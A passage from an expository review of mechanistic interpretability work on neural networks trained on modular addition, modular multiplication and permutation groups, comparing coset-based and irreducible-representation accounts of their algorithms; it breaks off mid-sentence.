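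Addition modulo a prime offers no useful cosets, because the group's only subgroup larger than the identity is the whole group, which has a single coset. A function that is constant on that coset is constant everywhere, so no neuron in a network for addition modulo 113 or 59 could distinguish inputs by exact coset membership. Finding waves in such a network is therefore no evidence against the coset account, unless that account is broadened to include approximate cosets, meaning numbers that lie close together on a neuron's circle. A direct comparison of the two accounts requires a group with a proper subgroup larger than the identity. The group must also be non-commutative to distinguish matrix products from products of single numbers.

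## Composite moduli and multiplication: exact and approximate cosets

When the modulus is composite, the group has nontrivial proper subgroups, and a wave can take exactly the same value on every member of a coset. In addition modulo 66, for example, a neuron might respond to x with cos(2πfx/66), where f = 11. Since 11/66 is 1/6, the response equals cos(2πx/6) and depends only on the remainder of x after division by 6. The eleven numbers 0, 6, 12, …, 60 form a subgroup, and the neuron gives all of them the value 1. The other five cosets, also with eleven members each, get 1/2, −1/2, −1, −1/2 and 1/2, in order of remainder. The angle 2πx/6 places all members of a coset at the same point on a circle, so the 66 numbers occupy only six positions.

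If the modulus is instead 67, which is prime, and f is still 11, no two numbers share a position. The number 6 lands one sixty-seventh of a turn short of 0 and gets the value 0.996, while 12 lands two sixty-sevenths short and gets 0.982. The eleven numbers reachable from 0 in at most five steps of 6 in either direction (37, 43, 49, 55, 61, 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30) all get values between 0.89 and 1. The neuron's output is therefore almost the same for all of them, although they are not a coset of any subgroup.

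In general, a wave of frequency f is constant on the cosets of a nontrivial subgroup exactly when f and the modulus n share a factor larger than 1. If their greatest common divisor is g, the n numbers occupy n/g positions, with g at each. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) call a set like the eleven numbers modulo 67 an approximate coset. They argue that networks trained on modular addition all follow one procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

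### The Chinese Remainder Theorem

The Chinese remainder theorem applies to a modulus that is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. A number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 together determine the number modulo 91. For example, among the numbers from 0 to 90, thirteen leave remainder 3 on division by 7 (3, 10, 17, 24 and so on), and seven leave remainder 10 on division by 13 (10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88). Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, so intersecting the two cosets identifies the number.

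One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. For 40 + 61, the remainders modulo 7 are 5 and 5, which add up to 3, and the remainders modulo 13 are 1 and 9, which add up to 10. The only number from 0 to 90 with remainders 3 and 10 is 10, so 40 + 61 is 10 modulo 91.

A network could represent these remainders with two waves, cos(2πx/7) at frequency 13 and cos(2πx/13) at frequency 7. If it scores each candidate z by the sum of the two waves at x + y − z, the correct answer scores 2. The best wrong answers, which are correct modulo 7 and off by one modulo 13, score 1.885. Exact cosets have no special advantage by this measure. Frequencies 1 and 10 share no factor with 91, yet their best wrong answer scores only 1.811. There is therefore little reason to expect a network that adds waves to favor frequencies that share a factor with the modulus.

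### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues start from a model of a single neuron, which they call a simple neuron. In the notation used for the one-hidden-layer MLP, and with preferred inputs s and t, it has

- l(x) = cos(2πf(x − s)/n)
- r(y) = cos(2πf(y − t)/n)
- u(z) = α cos(2πf(z − s − t)/n), with α positive.

The neuron responds most strongly to x = s and y = t, and it adds most to the logit of s + t. Its value before the ReLU is the sum of two waves that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fitted, with the phases written in terms of s and t.

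The step size d is the distance, in ordinary counting, between neighbours on the neuron's circle. If f and n have no common factor, d is the inverse of f modulo n, the number for which fd leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. For n = 67 and f = 11, d is 61, because 11 × 61 = 671 = 10 × 67 + 1. Going up by 61 modulo 67 is the same as going down by 6, which is why multiples of 6 lay close together in the example. If f and n have the greatest common divisor g, we first divide both by g, and each step then leads from one coset to the next. When the inputs are listed in the order 0, d, 2d and so on, the response of any simple neuron is a single slow wave of frequency 1. McCracken and colleagues show that neurons from an MLP, a clock transformer and a pizza transformer look alike after this relabelling.

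An approximate coset around a number c is then the set

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d},

where k₁ and k₂ can be any whole numbers from 1 to n. When f and n have a common factor, the definition applies to the smaller circle of cosets, so an approximate coset is a run of neighbouring exact ones.

Their main theorem about neurons states that a simple neuron in the first layer fires (is positive after the ReLU) on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer. A cosine is close to 1 near its peak, so the neuron responds strongly when x is within a few steps of s and y is within a few steps of t. If x = s + md and y = t + m′d, the correct answer is s + t + (m + m′)d, which is also only a few steps from s + t, the output that the neuron increases most. Under the theorem, neurons in later layers are active on combinations of approximate cosets because they receive weighted sums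 of these responses.

The resulting procedure resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Each frequency narrows the answer to an arc of its own circle, and the sum over several frequencies is highest where the arcs overlap, as with the five waves modulo 113.

### The number of frequencies

McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies this procedure needs. Suppose that a network uses m frequencies with equal weight, so that the score of z is a sum of m cosines and the correct answer scores m. Suppose also that the frequencies are random. The correct answer then leads every other candidate by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

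m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, a probability of 0.9 and a lead of 0.1 for each frequency, the numerator is 9.45 + 3.22 = 12.67 and the denominator is 3.45 − 1 = 2.45. So m must exceed about 5.2, which requires at least six frequencies. Because the modulus enters only through its logarithm, a modulus of about 10,000 requires only nine with the same settings.

McCracken and colleagues treat a wrong answer as dangerous if it lies near the correct one on all m circles. For small angles, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so the correct answer's lead over a wrong one is roughly proportional to the sum of their squared distances on the circles. They then estimate what share of all possible frequency choices leaves some wrong answer too close. They rightly call the argument a heuristic, because the small-angle formula is poor for distant points and the last step uses an approximation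 for large m, although m is around five.

The formula gives a number of frequencies that suffices when they are random, so a trained network can use fewer. With equal weights, the five frequencies in the modular-addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues give the correct answer a lead of 2.41, or 0.48 per frequency. For a lead of only 0.4 per frequency, the formula gives twelve. Either the estimate is loose or training produces frequencies that are better spread than random ones, and the formula alone doesn't show which.

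### Frequency counts in trained networks

Architecture strongly affects how many frequencies a network uses. McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs on the moduli from 59 to 66. In an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, the neurons together cover all of the roughly n/2 frequencies, about 30 here. MLPs with a trainable embedding or more hidden layers use only a handful. This explains why the one-layer networks in the earlier interpretability work, which all had embeddings, used so few.

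The effect of the embedding is odd, because an embedding followed by a linear layer can compute only what a single linear layer can. The embedding also does not restrict the network, since it has 128 entries for each of at most 66 numbers. Networks with and without the embedding can therefore compute the same functions, so the difference must come from training. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why it occurs. More frequencies would allow larger margins between the correct answer and the rest, so the networks with few frequencies are not the best solutions by that standard.

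To test the logarithmic relationship, they varied the modulus from 3 to 4,999 for MLPs and from 7 to 4,013 for transformers, including primes, powers of two and numbers with many divisors. Logarithmic curves fit the average counts closely for MLPs and for both kinds of attention. But they also changed the learning rate, weight decay and batch size as the modulus grew, so the curves do not isolate the effect of the modulus. In other runs, the network's width also affected the count.

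The simple-neuron model describes the first layer well. For n = 59, McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each architecture at each of four widths, from 512 to 16,384 neurons. A single wave fits most pre-activations, and weaker second frequencies like those Yip and colleagues studied become rarer as the layer gets wider. In separate experiments, they trained networks with up to four layers over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten networks at each setting. They then replaced the neurons with fitted waves and counted a setting as a success only if all ten networks kept 100% accuracy. A large share of the settings succeeded. In MLPs, separate waves in x and y were enough at every depth, but transformers also needed waves in x + y after the first layer.

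Adding layers reduced the number of frequencies slightly further, yet deeper networks had lower loss and wider margins. McCracken and colleagues suggest that later layers correct the first layer's errors by repeating its computation, but they did not test this interpretation separately.

Their plots also suggest a possible explanation for the embeddings that Zhong and colleagues could not classify because the numbers did not lie on circles. In a network trained modulo 91, the two largest principal components of the embedding both have frequency 35, and plotting them against each other gives a circle of 13 points with seven numbers at each. Each group of seven is an exact coset because 35 and 91 share the factor 7. But the third component has frequency 8, and plotting it against the first gives a tangled closed curve. Irregular shapes can therefore arise from pairing components with different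 frequencies, and need not indicate a different algorithm.

### What the word coset adds

On a prime modulus, an approximate coset is an arc of a circle after relabelling. Any wave is high on such an arc, so the theorem follows almost directly from the assumption that neurons compute waves. McCracken and colleagues note in their proof that all sinusoidal functions satisfy the theorem, and they credit the simplicity of the argument to the definition of approximate cosets. The important evidence is therefore that for single-frequency neurons, which the Fourier description of modular addition already predicts.

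The definition also sets no useful limit on the length of the arc, since k₁ and k₂ can be as large as n. A neuron can therefore fire on an approximate coset that covers almost the whole circle. Without a bias, for example, a simple neuron fires whenever the distance of x from s and the distance of y from t, measured along the circle, add up to less than half a turn. If y is exactly t, it fires for every x except one directly opposite s, so the correct answer can lie almost anywhere on the circle, and only the strength of the response indicates roughly where. An exact coset test is stricter, because the neuron must be silent unless the answer belongs to one coset.

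Approximate cosets also lack the properties that make cosets useful in algebra. Unlike exact cosets, arcs can overlap, and they grow when added together. Adding two arcs of eleven positions gives an arc of 21, and repeated addition soon fills the circle.

Composite moduli offer a real test because a network trained on them could favour frequencies that give exact cosets. For n = 66, McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks with one or four layers and found that every architecture favoured exact cosets. For n = 91, however, they trained 100,000 MLPs from different random starts and found that all frequencies appeared about equally often, as they did for the prime 89. They take the preference at 66 as strong evidence for their procedure, and the roughly equal counts at 89 and 91 as strong evidence that networks learn the same thing on prime and composite moduli. The counts do little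 to test the claim if both outcomes support it.

The size of the factors may explain the difference. At n = 66, a wave of frequency 33 depends only on whether a number is odd or even, and a wave of frequency 22 only on its remainder modulo 3, so their circles have two and three positions. McCracken and colleagues found that single waves fit the neurons at these two frequencies especially well, and that the network uses markedly fewer neurons for them than for other frequencies, including others with exact cosets. At n = 91, the smallest circle has seven positions. The preference may therefore be for circles with very few positions rather than for cosets. This would fit with McCracken and colleagues' remark that they found no meaningful distinction between neurons whose frequencies match a coset and those whose frequencies do not.

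One of their networks, trained modulo 91, shows how far the procedure is from the textbook theorem. Its groups of neurons have the main frequencies 35, 25, 8 and 42. Frequencies 35 and 42 are multiples of 7, so they depend only on the remainder modulo 13. The theorem also requires the remainder modulo 7, but no group isolates it. That information has to come from frequencies 25 and 8, which match no coset.

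The group at frequency 42 has only four neurons, and their waves contain all six frequencies that are multiples of 7. Each of these neurons is constant on exact cosets but does not belong to a single irrep, so cosets describe it more simply than irreps do. But deleting all four hardly changed the network's accuracy, so this example does not show that the network relies on them. About a quarter of the runs modulo 91 contained neurons that mix frequencies, though not all of these mixtures match exact cosets.

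The term is still useful because it covers prime and composite moduli with one definition and conveys that each frequency rules out some candidates without identifying the answer. It is not evidence against describing the networks with irreps, because on a cyclic group the same waves are the irreps. McCracken and colleagues themselves describe the embedding as containing projections of rotation matrices onto single directions. Their conjecture that networks trained on any group will have exact or approximate coset circuits therefore needs evidence from noncommutative groups.

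### Multiplication modulo a prime

Exact cosets also arise in multiplication, even when the modulus is prime. As Power and colleagues noted, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p amounts to adding exponents modulo p − 1. The number g whose powers give all the others is a generator, and the exponent is the discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, with the generator 3, the logarithms are:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
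|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The logarithms add modulo 6. For example, 4 and 5 have logarithms 4 and 5, which add to 9 and leave 3, the logarithm of 6, so 4 × 5 is 6 modulo 7. For any odd prime p, p − 1 is even, so the numbers with even logarithms form a subgroup. These are the squares, which modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4. Multiplication modulo 113 therefore has nontrivial proper subgroups, although addition modulo 113 does not.

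Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) used this relabelling in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* to write down weights for an MLP that multiplies. Each hidden neuron adds a wave in the logarithm of x to a wave in the logarithm of y and squares the sum. Zero has no logarithm, so a separate neuron handles it. They then trained MLPs with 500 squaring neurons on half of the multiplication table modulo 97. After the networks generalised, each neuron's weights were concentrated on a few frequencies when the numbers were ordered by their logarithms, much as in the hand-written solution.

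The same trick suggests which operations networks learn. Doshi and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary two-layer MLP reaches 100% test accuracy on operations of the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), where each input can be relabelled, added to the other and relabelled again, but not on others. Multiplication has this form because the product is g raised to the sum of the inputs' logarithms. The conjecture is unproven, but it fits their training runs and the failure of Power and colleagues' networks to learn x³ + xy² + y. The limit concerns what training finds, since Doshi and colleagues could combine hand-written adding and multiplying networks into larger ones that compute other polynomials.

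This structure also appears in models other than neural networks. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) studied kernel machines, which fit the training data by solving a linear system and have no hidden layers. The procedure fits the data, records in a feature matrix which input directions affect the output most, transforms the inputs with that matrix, and repeats. For addition modulo 61, the part of the matrix that links the two inputs becomes circulant, meaning that its entries are constant along diagonals that wrap around the matrix. For multiplication, the same diagonals appear only after the rows and columns are reordered by discrete logarithm. Neural networks with one hidden layer and squared activations gave the same result.

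After a discrete Fourier transform, a circulant matrix simply scales each frequency separately. Mallinar and colleagues also tested whether this structure helps a network learn. They multiplied the inputs by a random circulant matrix, which they relabelled by discrete logarithm for multiplication, and trained networks on 17.5% of the table. These networks reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks with ordinary inputs had not done so after 3,000. Because the matrix was random apart from its circulant form, the benefit did not depend on choosing particular frequencies in advance.

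*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) applies the analysis to the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues. The model was trained on 30% of the products of the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113, and it generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. The Fourier spectrum of the embedding is almost flat when the numbers are in their usual order, but when they are ordered by discrete logarithm, only frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 stand out. Of the 512 neurons, 496 have more than 85% of their Fourier energy at a single frequency in logarithmic order, and none do in the usual order.

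Nguyen concludes that earlier reports of a dense spectrum for multiplication came from putting the labels in the wrong order. The warning is fair because shuffling the labels can make a simple wave look like noise. But he counts Doshi and colleagues among those who missed the structure, although they had reordered the weights by discrete logarithm before measuring their frequencies.

Three of the four key frequencies group the numbers into exact cosets. There are 112 logarithms, so frequency 56 takes only the values 1 and −1 and separates squares from non-squares. Frequency 8 has 14 positions with eight numbers at each, and frequency 2 has 56 positions, each with a number and its negative. Of the 56 possible frequencies, 32 share a factor with 112, so finding three among the key frequencies is not evidence of a preference for cosets. All even frequencies give a number and its negative the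 same value, so in the idealised algorithm only frequency 47 separates the correct answer from its negative. If the network follows that algorithm, removing frequency 47 should leave it unable to distinguish the two.

Nguyen reports no ablations, so his evidence is more about how the weights and activations are structured than about how the networks use them. He found sparse spectra with four to seven key frequencies at ten primes from 59 to 113. Across random starts at 113, about 80% of the networks showed the mechanism. He calls it universal on that basis, but about a fifth of the networks remain unexplained.

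### Multiplication when some numbers have no inverse

With a composite modulus, the nonzero numbers no longer form a group under multiplication. Modulo 15, multiplying 4, 9 or 14 by 3 gives 12 each time. No further multiplication can recover the original number, so 3 has no inverse. The three numbers form a coset under addition, and a correct network must give the same output for all of them when the other factor is 3. In the irrep account of Chughtai and colleagues, the network scores a candidate answer z by multiplying the product by the inverse of z, but candidates such as 12 have no inverse.

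Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, propose that the network uses a local inverse instead. They sort the numbers into classes by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 15, the class with greatest common divisor 3 consists of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Multiplying any of these by 6 leaves it unchanged, so 6 acts as an identity within the class. The local inverse of 12 is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15. To score 12 as a candidate for the product 4 × 3, one multiplies 4 × 3 by this inverse. The result is again 6, the local identity, where the characters reach their maximum. Every class is a group under multiplication if the modulus is square-free, meaning that it isn't divisible by the square of any prime.

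They trained the one-layer transformer on 30% of the table modulo 165 = 3 × 5 × 11 and analysed the eight classes separately. Within each of the larger classes, a few frequencies account for at least 94% of the embedding's variance. They then used the characters at the key frequencies to predict the logits.

| Greatest common divisor of the product with 165 | Numbers in the class | Key frequencies | Inputs used in the fit, by class | Logit variance explained |
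|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 1 and 1 | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 1 and 3 | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 1 and 5 | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 1 and 11 | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 3 and 5 | 95.2% |
| 33 | 4 | not reported | 3 and 11 | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | not reported | 5 and 11 | 99.4% |

The eighth class contains only zero. The best fit, 99.4%, is the least informative because it comes from a class with just two candidates, where a nearly constant gap between them is enough to produce it. In the largest class, which is the hardest test, the characters leave more than a quarter of the variance unexplained. Chen and colleagues suggest that distorted waves or class-specific corrections may account for the rest.

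They also propose that attention routes the product to the right class and that the network then compares candidates within that class. In one attention head, the weights form blocks that follow the classes, and its output matrix is nearly confined to a few dimensions, which line up with the directions the class embeddings use. The other three heads show finer periodic patterns. However, the task does not require routing by attention, since an MLP without attention learned it equally well and generalised sooner. Chen and colleagues suppose that the MLP does the routing itself.

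The network might use a simpler method based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A number modulo 165 is determined by its remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11, and multiplication acts on each remainder separately. For each prime, the network could use waves in the logarithm of the remainder and set them to zero when the remainder is zero. These functions respect multiplication for all inputs, so the same waves would serve several classes without a separate routing step. The network would also need to record which remainders are zero. Chen and colleagues found that different classes reuse the same frequencies for their shared factors. Their observations do not show whether the network uses one shared set of waves or a separate computation for each class.

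An experiment that removed the waves for one prime, or swapped the class information between two inputs, could help settle this. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as only correlational and leave such interventions for later work. Their scheme also does not extend directly to moduli that are not square-free. Modulo 9, for example, 3 and 6 form a class, but multiplying either number by itself or by the other gives 0, so the class has neither an identity nor local inverses.

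## Permutation groups: the account by irreducible representations

Adding angles cannot reproduce the product of two permutations, because angles have the same sum in either order, while xy and yx are usually different permutations. Matrix products depend on the order. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks compose group elements by multiplying irrep matrices. They called this procedure group composition via representations, and the claim that trained networks follow it is the irrep account. For a single irrep ρ, the procedure has three steps.

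1. The embeddings turn x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).
3. The output weights contain ρ(z⁻¹) for every candidate z. The logit of z is the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), which is the character of xyz⁻¹.

Step 3 needs only linear weights, because the trace of a product of two d × d matrices is a sum of d² terms, each an entry of ρ(xy) times a number that depends only on z. A network can also run the procedure for several irreps at once and add the logits.

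### Why the trace is largest at the right answer

Every element g of a finite group has a power equal to the identity, so some power of ρ(g) is the identity matrix. The d eigenvalues of ρ(g) are therefore complex numbers of absolute value 1, and the trace is their sum. This sum equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1, in which case ρ(g) is the identity matrix. If ρ is faithful and g = xyz⁻¹, the trace therefore equals d only when z = xy.

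In S_5, for example, the 5 × 5 matrix of a permutation has a 1 on its diagonal for each object that stays in place, so its trace is the number of fixed points. As in S_3, splitting off the lists with all entries equal subtracts 1 from the trace and leaves the four-dimensional standard irrep, whose character is the number of fixed points minus one. Multiplying each standard matrix by the sign of its permutation gives another four-dimensional irrep, the sign-standard irrep.

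| Type of permutation | Number in S_5 | Fixed points | Standard character | Sign character | Sign-standard character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One swap | 10 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three-cycle | 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-cycle and a swap | 20 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Four-cycle | 30 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Five-cycle | 24 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

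The fixed points of xyz⁻¹ correspond to the objects that xy and z send to the same place. The standard irrep therefore scores a candidate by counting the objects on which it agrees with the correct answer and subtracting one. Suppose the correct answer is the five-cycle (1 2 3 4 5). The four-cycle (1 2 3 4) also sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, so it scores 2, while the correct answer scores 4. Ten candidates score 2, each one swap away from the correct answer.

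The sign irrep cannot identify the answer alone, since 60 permutations share each parity. But it complements the standard irrep, whose ten runners-up all have the wrong parity. If a network adds the sign character with at least half the weight of the standard one, the correct answer's lead grows from 2 to 3, and the new runners-up are the candidates that differ from it by a three-cycle.

Modular addition is the special case in which the matrices are rotations of the plane. With w = 2πf/n, the product ρ(x)ρ(y) rotates the plane by w(x+y), and its entries are, up to sign, the cosine and sine of that angle, which Fourier multiplication computes. Multiplying by ρ(z⁻¹) rotates the plane back by wz, and the trace of the result is 2 cos(w(x+y−z)), twice the clock's logit.

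### The evidence from a network trained on S_5

Chughtai and colleagues examined one MLP in detail. They had trained it on 40% of the multiplication table for S_5, and it reached a test loss of 2.38 × 10⁻⁶. They first compared its 1.7 million logits with the characters of the six nontrivial irreps. The cosine similarity was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the rest. Characters of different irreps are orthogonal, so the squares of these similarities can be added, and the two characters together explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Discarding the remaining 15% did not harm the network's performance.

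Any logits that depend only on the cycle type of the permutation xyz⁻¹ are weighted sums of characters, so the informative part of the match between logits and characters is the small number of irreps, as with the cosines in modular addition. The match also doesn't show how the network computes the logits, since Stander and colleagues interpret the same correlation as a count of the cosets that xy and z share.

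The same two irreps appear in the weights. The matrix entries of the standard irrep, taken as functions on the group, span 16 of the 120 dimensions, and the sign irrep spans one. A random embedding would therefore have about 13% of its variance in the standard irrep and less than 1% in the sign irrep. In the trained network, both input embeddings have 93.0% of their variance in the standard irrep and 6.95% in the sign irrep, with almost none elsewhere. The output weights have 84.5% and 9.58%, with 5.96% elsewhere.

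This shows that each neuron's response to an input is a combination of irrep entries, which is a weaker finding than a look-up table of whole matrices. The percentages would be the same whichever of the infinitely many combinations of the sixteen entries a neuron used. When Stander and colleagues tried to replicate the result, they could find such a table only for the sign irrep.

After the ReLU, 119 neurons use only the standard irrep, seven use only the sign irrep, and two never fire. For each set of neurons, Chughtai and colleagues split the variance over all inputs into parts that come from ρ(x), ρ(y) and ρ(xy).

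| Neurons | From ρ(x) | From ρ(y) | From ρ(xy) | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The product thus accounts for only about a ninth of what the standard neurons do. The researchers could still recover the standard matrices of xy from the activations, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. But they first projected the activations onto the space spanned by the entries of ρ(xy), and a change of basis within that space can produce the entries exactly as long as all sixteen dimensions are present. The recovery therefore shows that no part of the product matrix is missing, but does not independently confirm that the network computes the product as a matrix.

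The ablations give stronger evidence that the ρ(xy) part matters. Uniform guessing among 120 candidates gives a loss of 4.79.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Neuron activations lose ρ(xy) for the standard irrep | 7.55 |
| Neuron activations lose ρ(xy) for the sign irrep | 0.0009 |
| Exact entries of ρ(xy) replace the neuron activations | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Output weights keep only what lies outside the two irreps | 4.80 |
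| Logits lose the standard character | 7.23 |
| Logits lose the sign character | 0.0006 |
| Logits lose both characters | 7.60 |

Removing ρ(x), ρ(y) or the unexplained part from the activations has no effect, although together they make up almost 90% of the standard neurons' variance. The standard irrep accounts for nearly all of the network's performance. Removing the sign irrep raises the loss by a factor of several hundred, but the loss is still tiny because the standard irrep is enough to identify the answer.

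### Other groups, architectures and random starts

Chughtai and colleagues then applied these measurements to 56 networks, training both architectures on each of seven groups from four random starts. They counted an irrep as key to a network if the cosine similarity between its character and the logits exceeded 0.005. The table gives the average share of the MLPs' left embedding that lies in the key irreps, and the lowest and highest shares of logit variance that the characters explain in any run.

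| Group | Elements | Left embedding in key irreps, MLPs | Logit variance explained, MLPs | Logit variance explained, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 113 | 99.5% | 92.7–98.1% | 95.2–97.9% |
| Addition modulo 118 | 118 | 99.8% | 96.8–98.3% | 97.3–98.6% |
| Symmetries of a 59-sided polygon | 118 | 99.7% | 48.7–56.8% | 46.4–67.5% |
| Symmetries of a 61-sided polygon | 122 | 99.3% | 50.3–55.0% | 40.9–59.5% |
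| S_5 | 120 | 100.0% | 39.1–84.8% | 59.1–73.5% |
| S_6 | 720 | 99.7% | 34.5–64.2% | 44.5–65.7% |
| A_5 | 60 | 99.0% | 43.9–51.4% | 25.2–63.3% |

The embeddings support the account for every group, but the logits support it only for the two cyclic groups. Characters explain less than 60% of the logit variance in 32 of the 40 networks trained on noncommutative groups. They explain the most in the S_5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied in detail, so that network is the most favourable case rather than a typical one.

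They attribute the shortfall to the ReLU, which can only approximate a product and adds unwanted terms that the output weights cannot fully separate from ρ(xy). Their ablations give this some support. In the S_5 MLPs, keeping only the ρ(xy) part of the activations lowered the average loss from about 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, so these networks don't need the rest. The same ablation worked less well in some other networks, including one transformer for addition modulo 118, whose loss rose to about 1. Even where the extra terms are harmless, a complete account should describe them, and in most of the noncommutative networks they make up about half of the output's variance.

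Varying the size of the S_5 network between 32 and 256 hidden neurons did not noticeably change which irreps appeared. Smaller networks often failed to generalise, but those that succeeded passed the same tests.

### Strong and weak universality

These comparisons were meant to test universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. (A circuit is a set of connected weights that together do one identifiable job.) Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways, from weak universality, in which the networks share underlying principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily.

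They found evidence for the weak version and against the strong one. Every network used features from the group's list of irreps, but which irreps it used varied with the random initialization. Of the four transformers trained on S_5, two learned the sign and standard irreps and two learned the sign and sign-standard irreps. One transformer solved S_6 with a single five-dimensional irrep. The features also varied with architecture. For addition modulo 113, the MLPs used 10 to 15 frequencies, while the transformers, which had more parameters, used only three or four.

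The order in which networks learned the irreps also varied. Networks trained on S_5 consistently learned the sign irrep first, even when they never generalised, but after that they sometimes learned larger irreps before smaller ones. The main S_5 network learned the sign irrep around epoch 250 and the standard irrep only around epoch 50,000. In another run, the loss fell in two stages because the network learned a five-dimensional irrep around epoch 100,000, after it had begun to generalise with the standard one.

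A complete explanation of one network may therefore cover only part of what other networks trained on the same task do. The main S_5 network uses two of the six nontrivial irreps, and Chughtai and colleagues found the others in use only by training more networks. They suggest that researchers could build a "periodic table" of possible features in this way. Their measurements are better evidence for such a table than for a shared algorithm, because most of them test which irreps are present and not how the neurons combine them.

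### Which irreps a network learns

To see which irreps networks tend to learn, Chughtai and colleagues trained the MLP on S_5 from 50 random starts. The sign and standard irreps appeared most often. The sign-standard irrep and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, at about equal rates, and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Most runs ended with two key irreps.

They had expected networks to learn low-dimensional irreps. The two four-dimensional irreps are the smallest faithful ones, so a network should have learned either or both, with no preference between them and no need for anything larger. But networks also learned five-dimensional irreps, and they favoured the standard irrep over the sign-standard one. That preference is especially puzzling because, as they point out, the sign-standard irrep performs better for the same total weight. The characters make this plausible,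 since the best wrong answers score 1 with the sign-standard irrep and 2 with the standard one, so the correct answer leads by 3 instead of 2. If a network has already learned the sign irrep, the lead is 3 with either one, which removes most of the sign-standard irrep's advantage but gives no reason to favour the standard irrep.

Chughtai and colleagues also wondered whether one could predict the choice from the initial weights. Later work on simpler versions of the problem suggests that one can, at least for single neurons. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that, for modular addition under a simplified initialisation, the ranking of a neuron's frequencies is fixed from the start, so one can tell before training which frequency will dominate.

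He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, for general finite groups, each neuron almost surely settles on one nontrivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different). The proof covers an idealised early stage of training, with neurons that square their input and the whole table as training data. In their experiments on S_4, more neurons settled on high-dimensional irreps than on low-dimensional ones. They attribute this to the larger share of the random initial weights that falls in the high-dimensional irreps. The pattern in S_5 is roughly the opposite, but the group, the nonlinearity and the training data all differ, and He and colleagues count neurons, whereas Chughtai and colleagues count networks.

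In their theory, each neuron maximises a quantity that treats the standard and sign-standard irreps identically, because both are real and have the same dimension. Random initial weights favour neither, so the two should be equally common under these assumptions. The preference must therefore come from something the theory leaves out, such as the ReLU, weight decay or the interaction between neurons. In 2024, Wu and colleagues had already traced it to the number of ReLU neurons that each irrep requires.

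### The missing multiplication

The main gap in the irrep account is also at the ReLU. Chughtai and colleagues show that the hidden layer receives combinations of the entries of ρ(x) and ρ(y), and that its output includes ρ(xy). They do not show how the neurons compute ρ(xy) from these inputs, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers.

There the calculation is simple. If s and t are the signs of x and y, each 1 or −1, then

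ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st.

One of the first two terms is 2 when the signs are equal, and one of the last two is 2 when they are opposite. The seven sign neurons in the main network cover these four forms, with some repeated, and the output weights supply the plus and minus signs. The formula gives the exact product only because s and t can each take just two values.

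Chughtai and colleagues sketch how ReLUs could multiply the matrices of larger irreps. Most entries of these matrices are −1, 0 or 1, and four ReLUs can multiply two such numbers if each ReLU first subtracts 1 from its input. However, the hidden layer in their MLP has no bias term to supply this constant. The embeddings could supply it, but a constant belongs to the trivial irrep, and the embeddings of the main network have practically no component there.

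The main network also has too few neurons to follow this recipe literally. It has 119 standard neurons, while multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices entry by entry takes 64 multiplications, or 256 neurons at four per multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues expect networks to use a more efficient method, such as Strassen's algorithm, but that still takes 49 multiplications, or 196 neurons.

Squaring neurons offer a clearer picture of how a matrix product could arise. The square of l(x) + r(y) contains the product 2 l(x) r(y), so each neuron can multiply two numbers exactly. The theorem of He and colleagues also says which numbers. For a real irrep, and up to scale, a trained neuron has three vectors a, b and c such that

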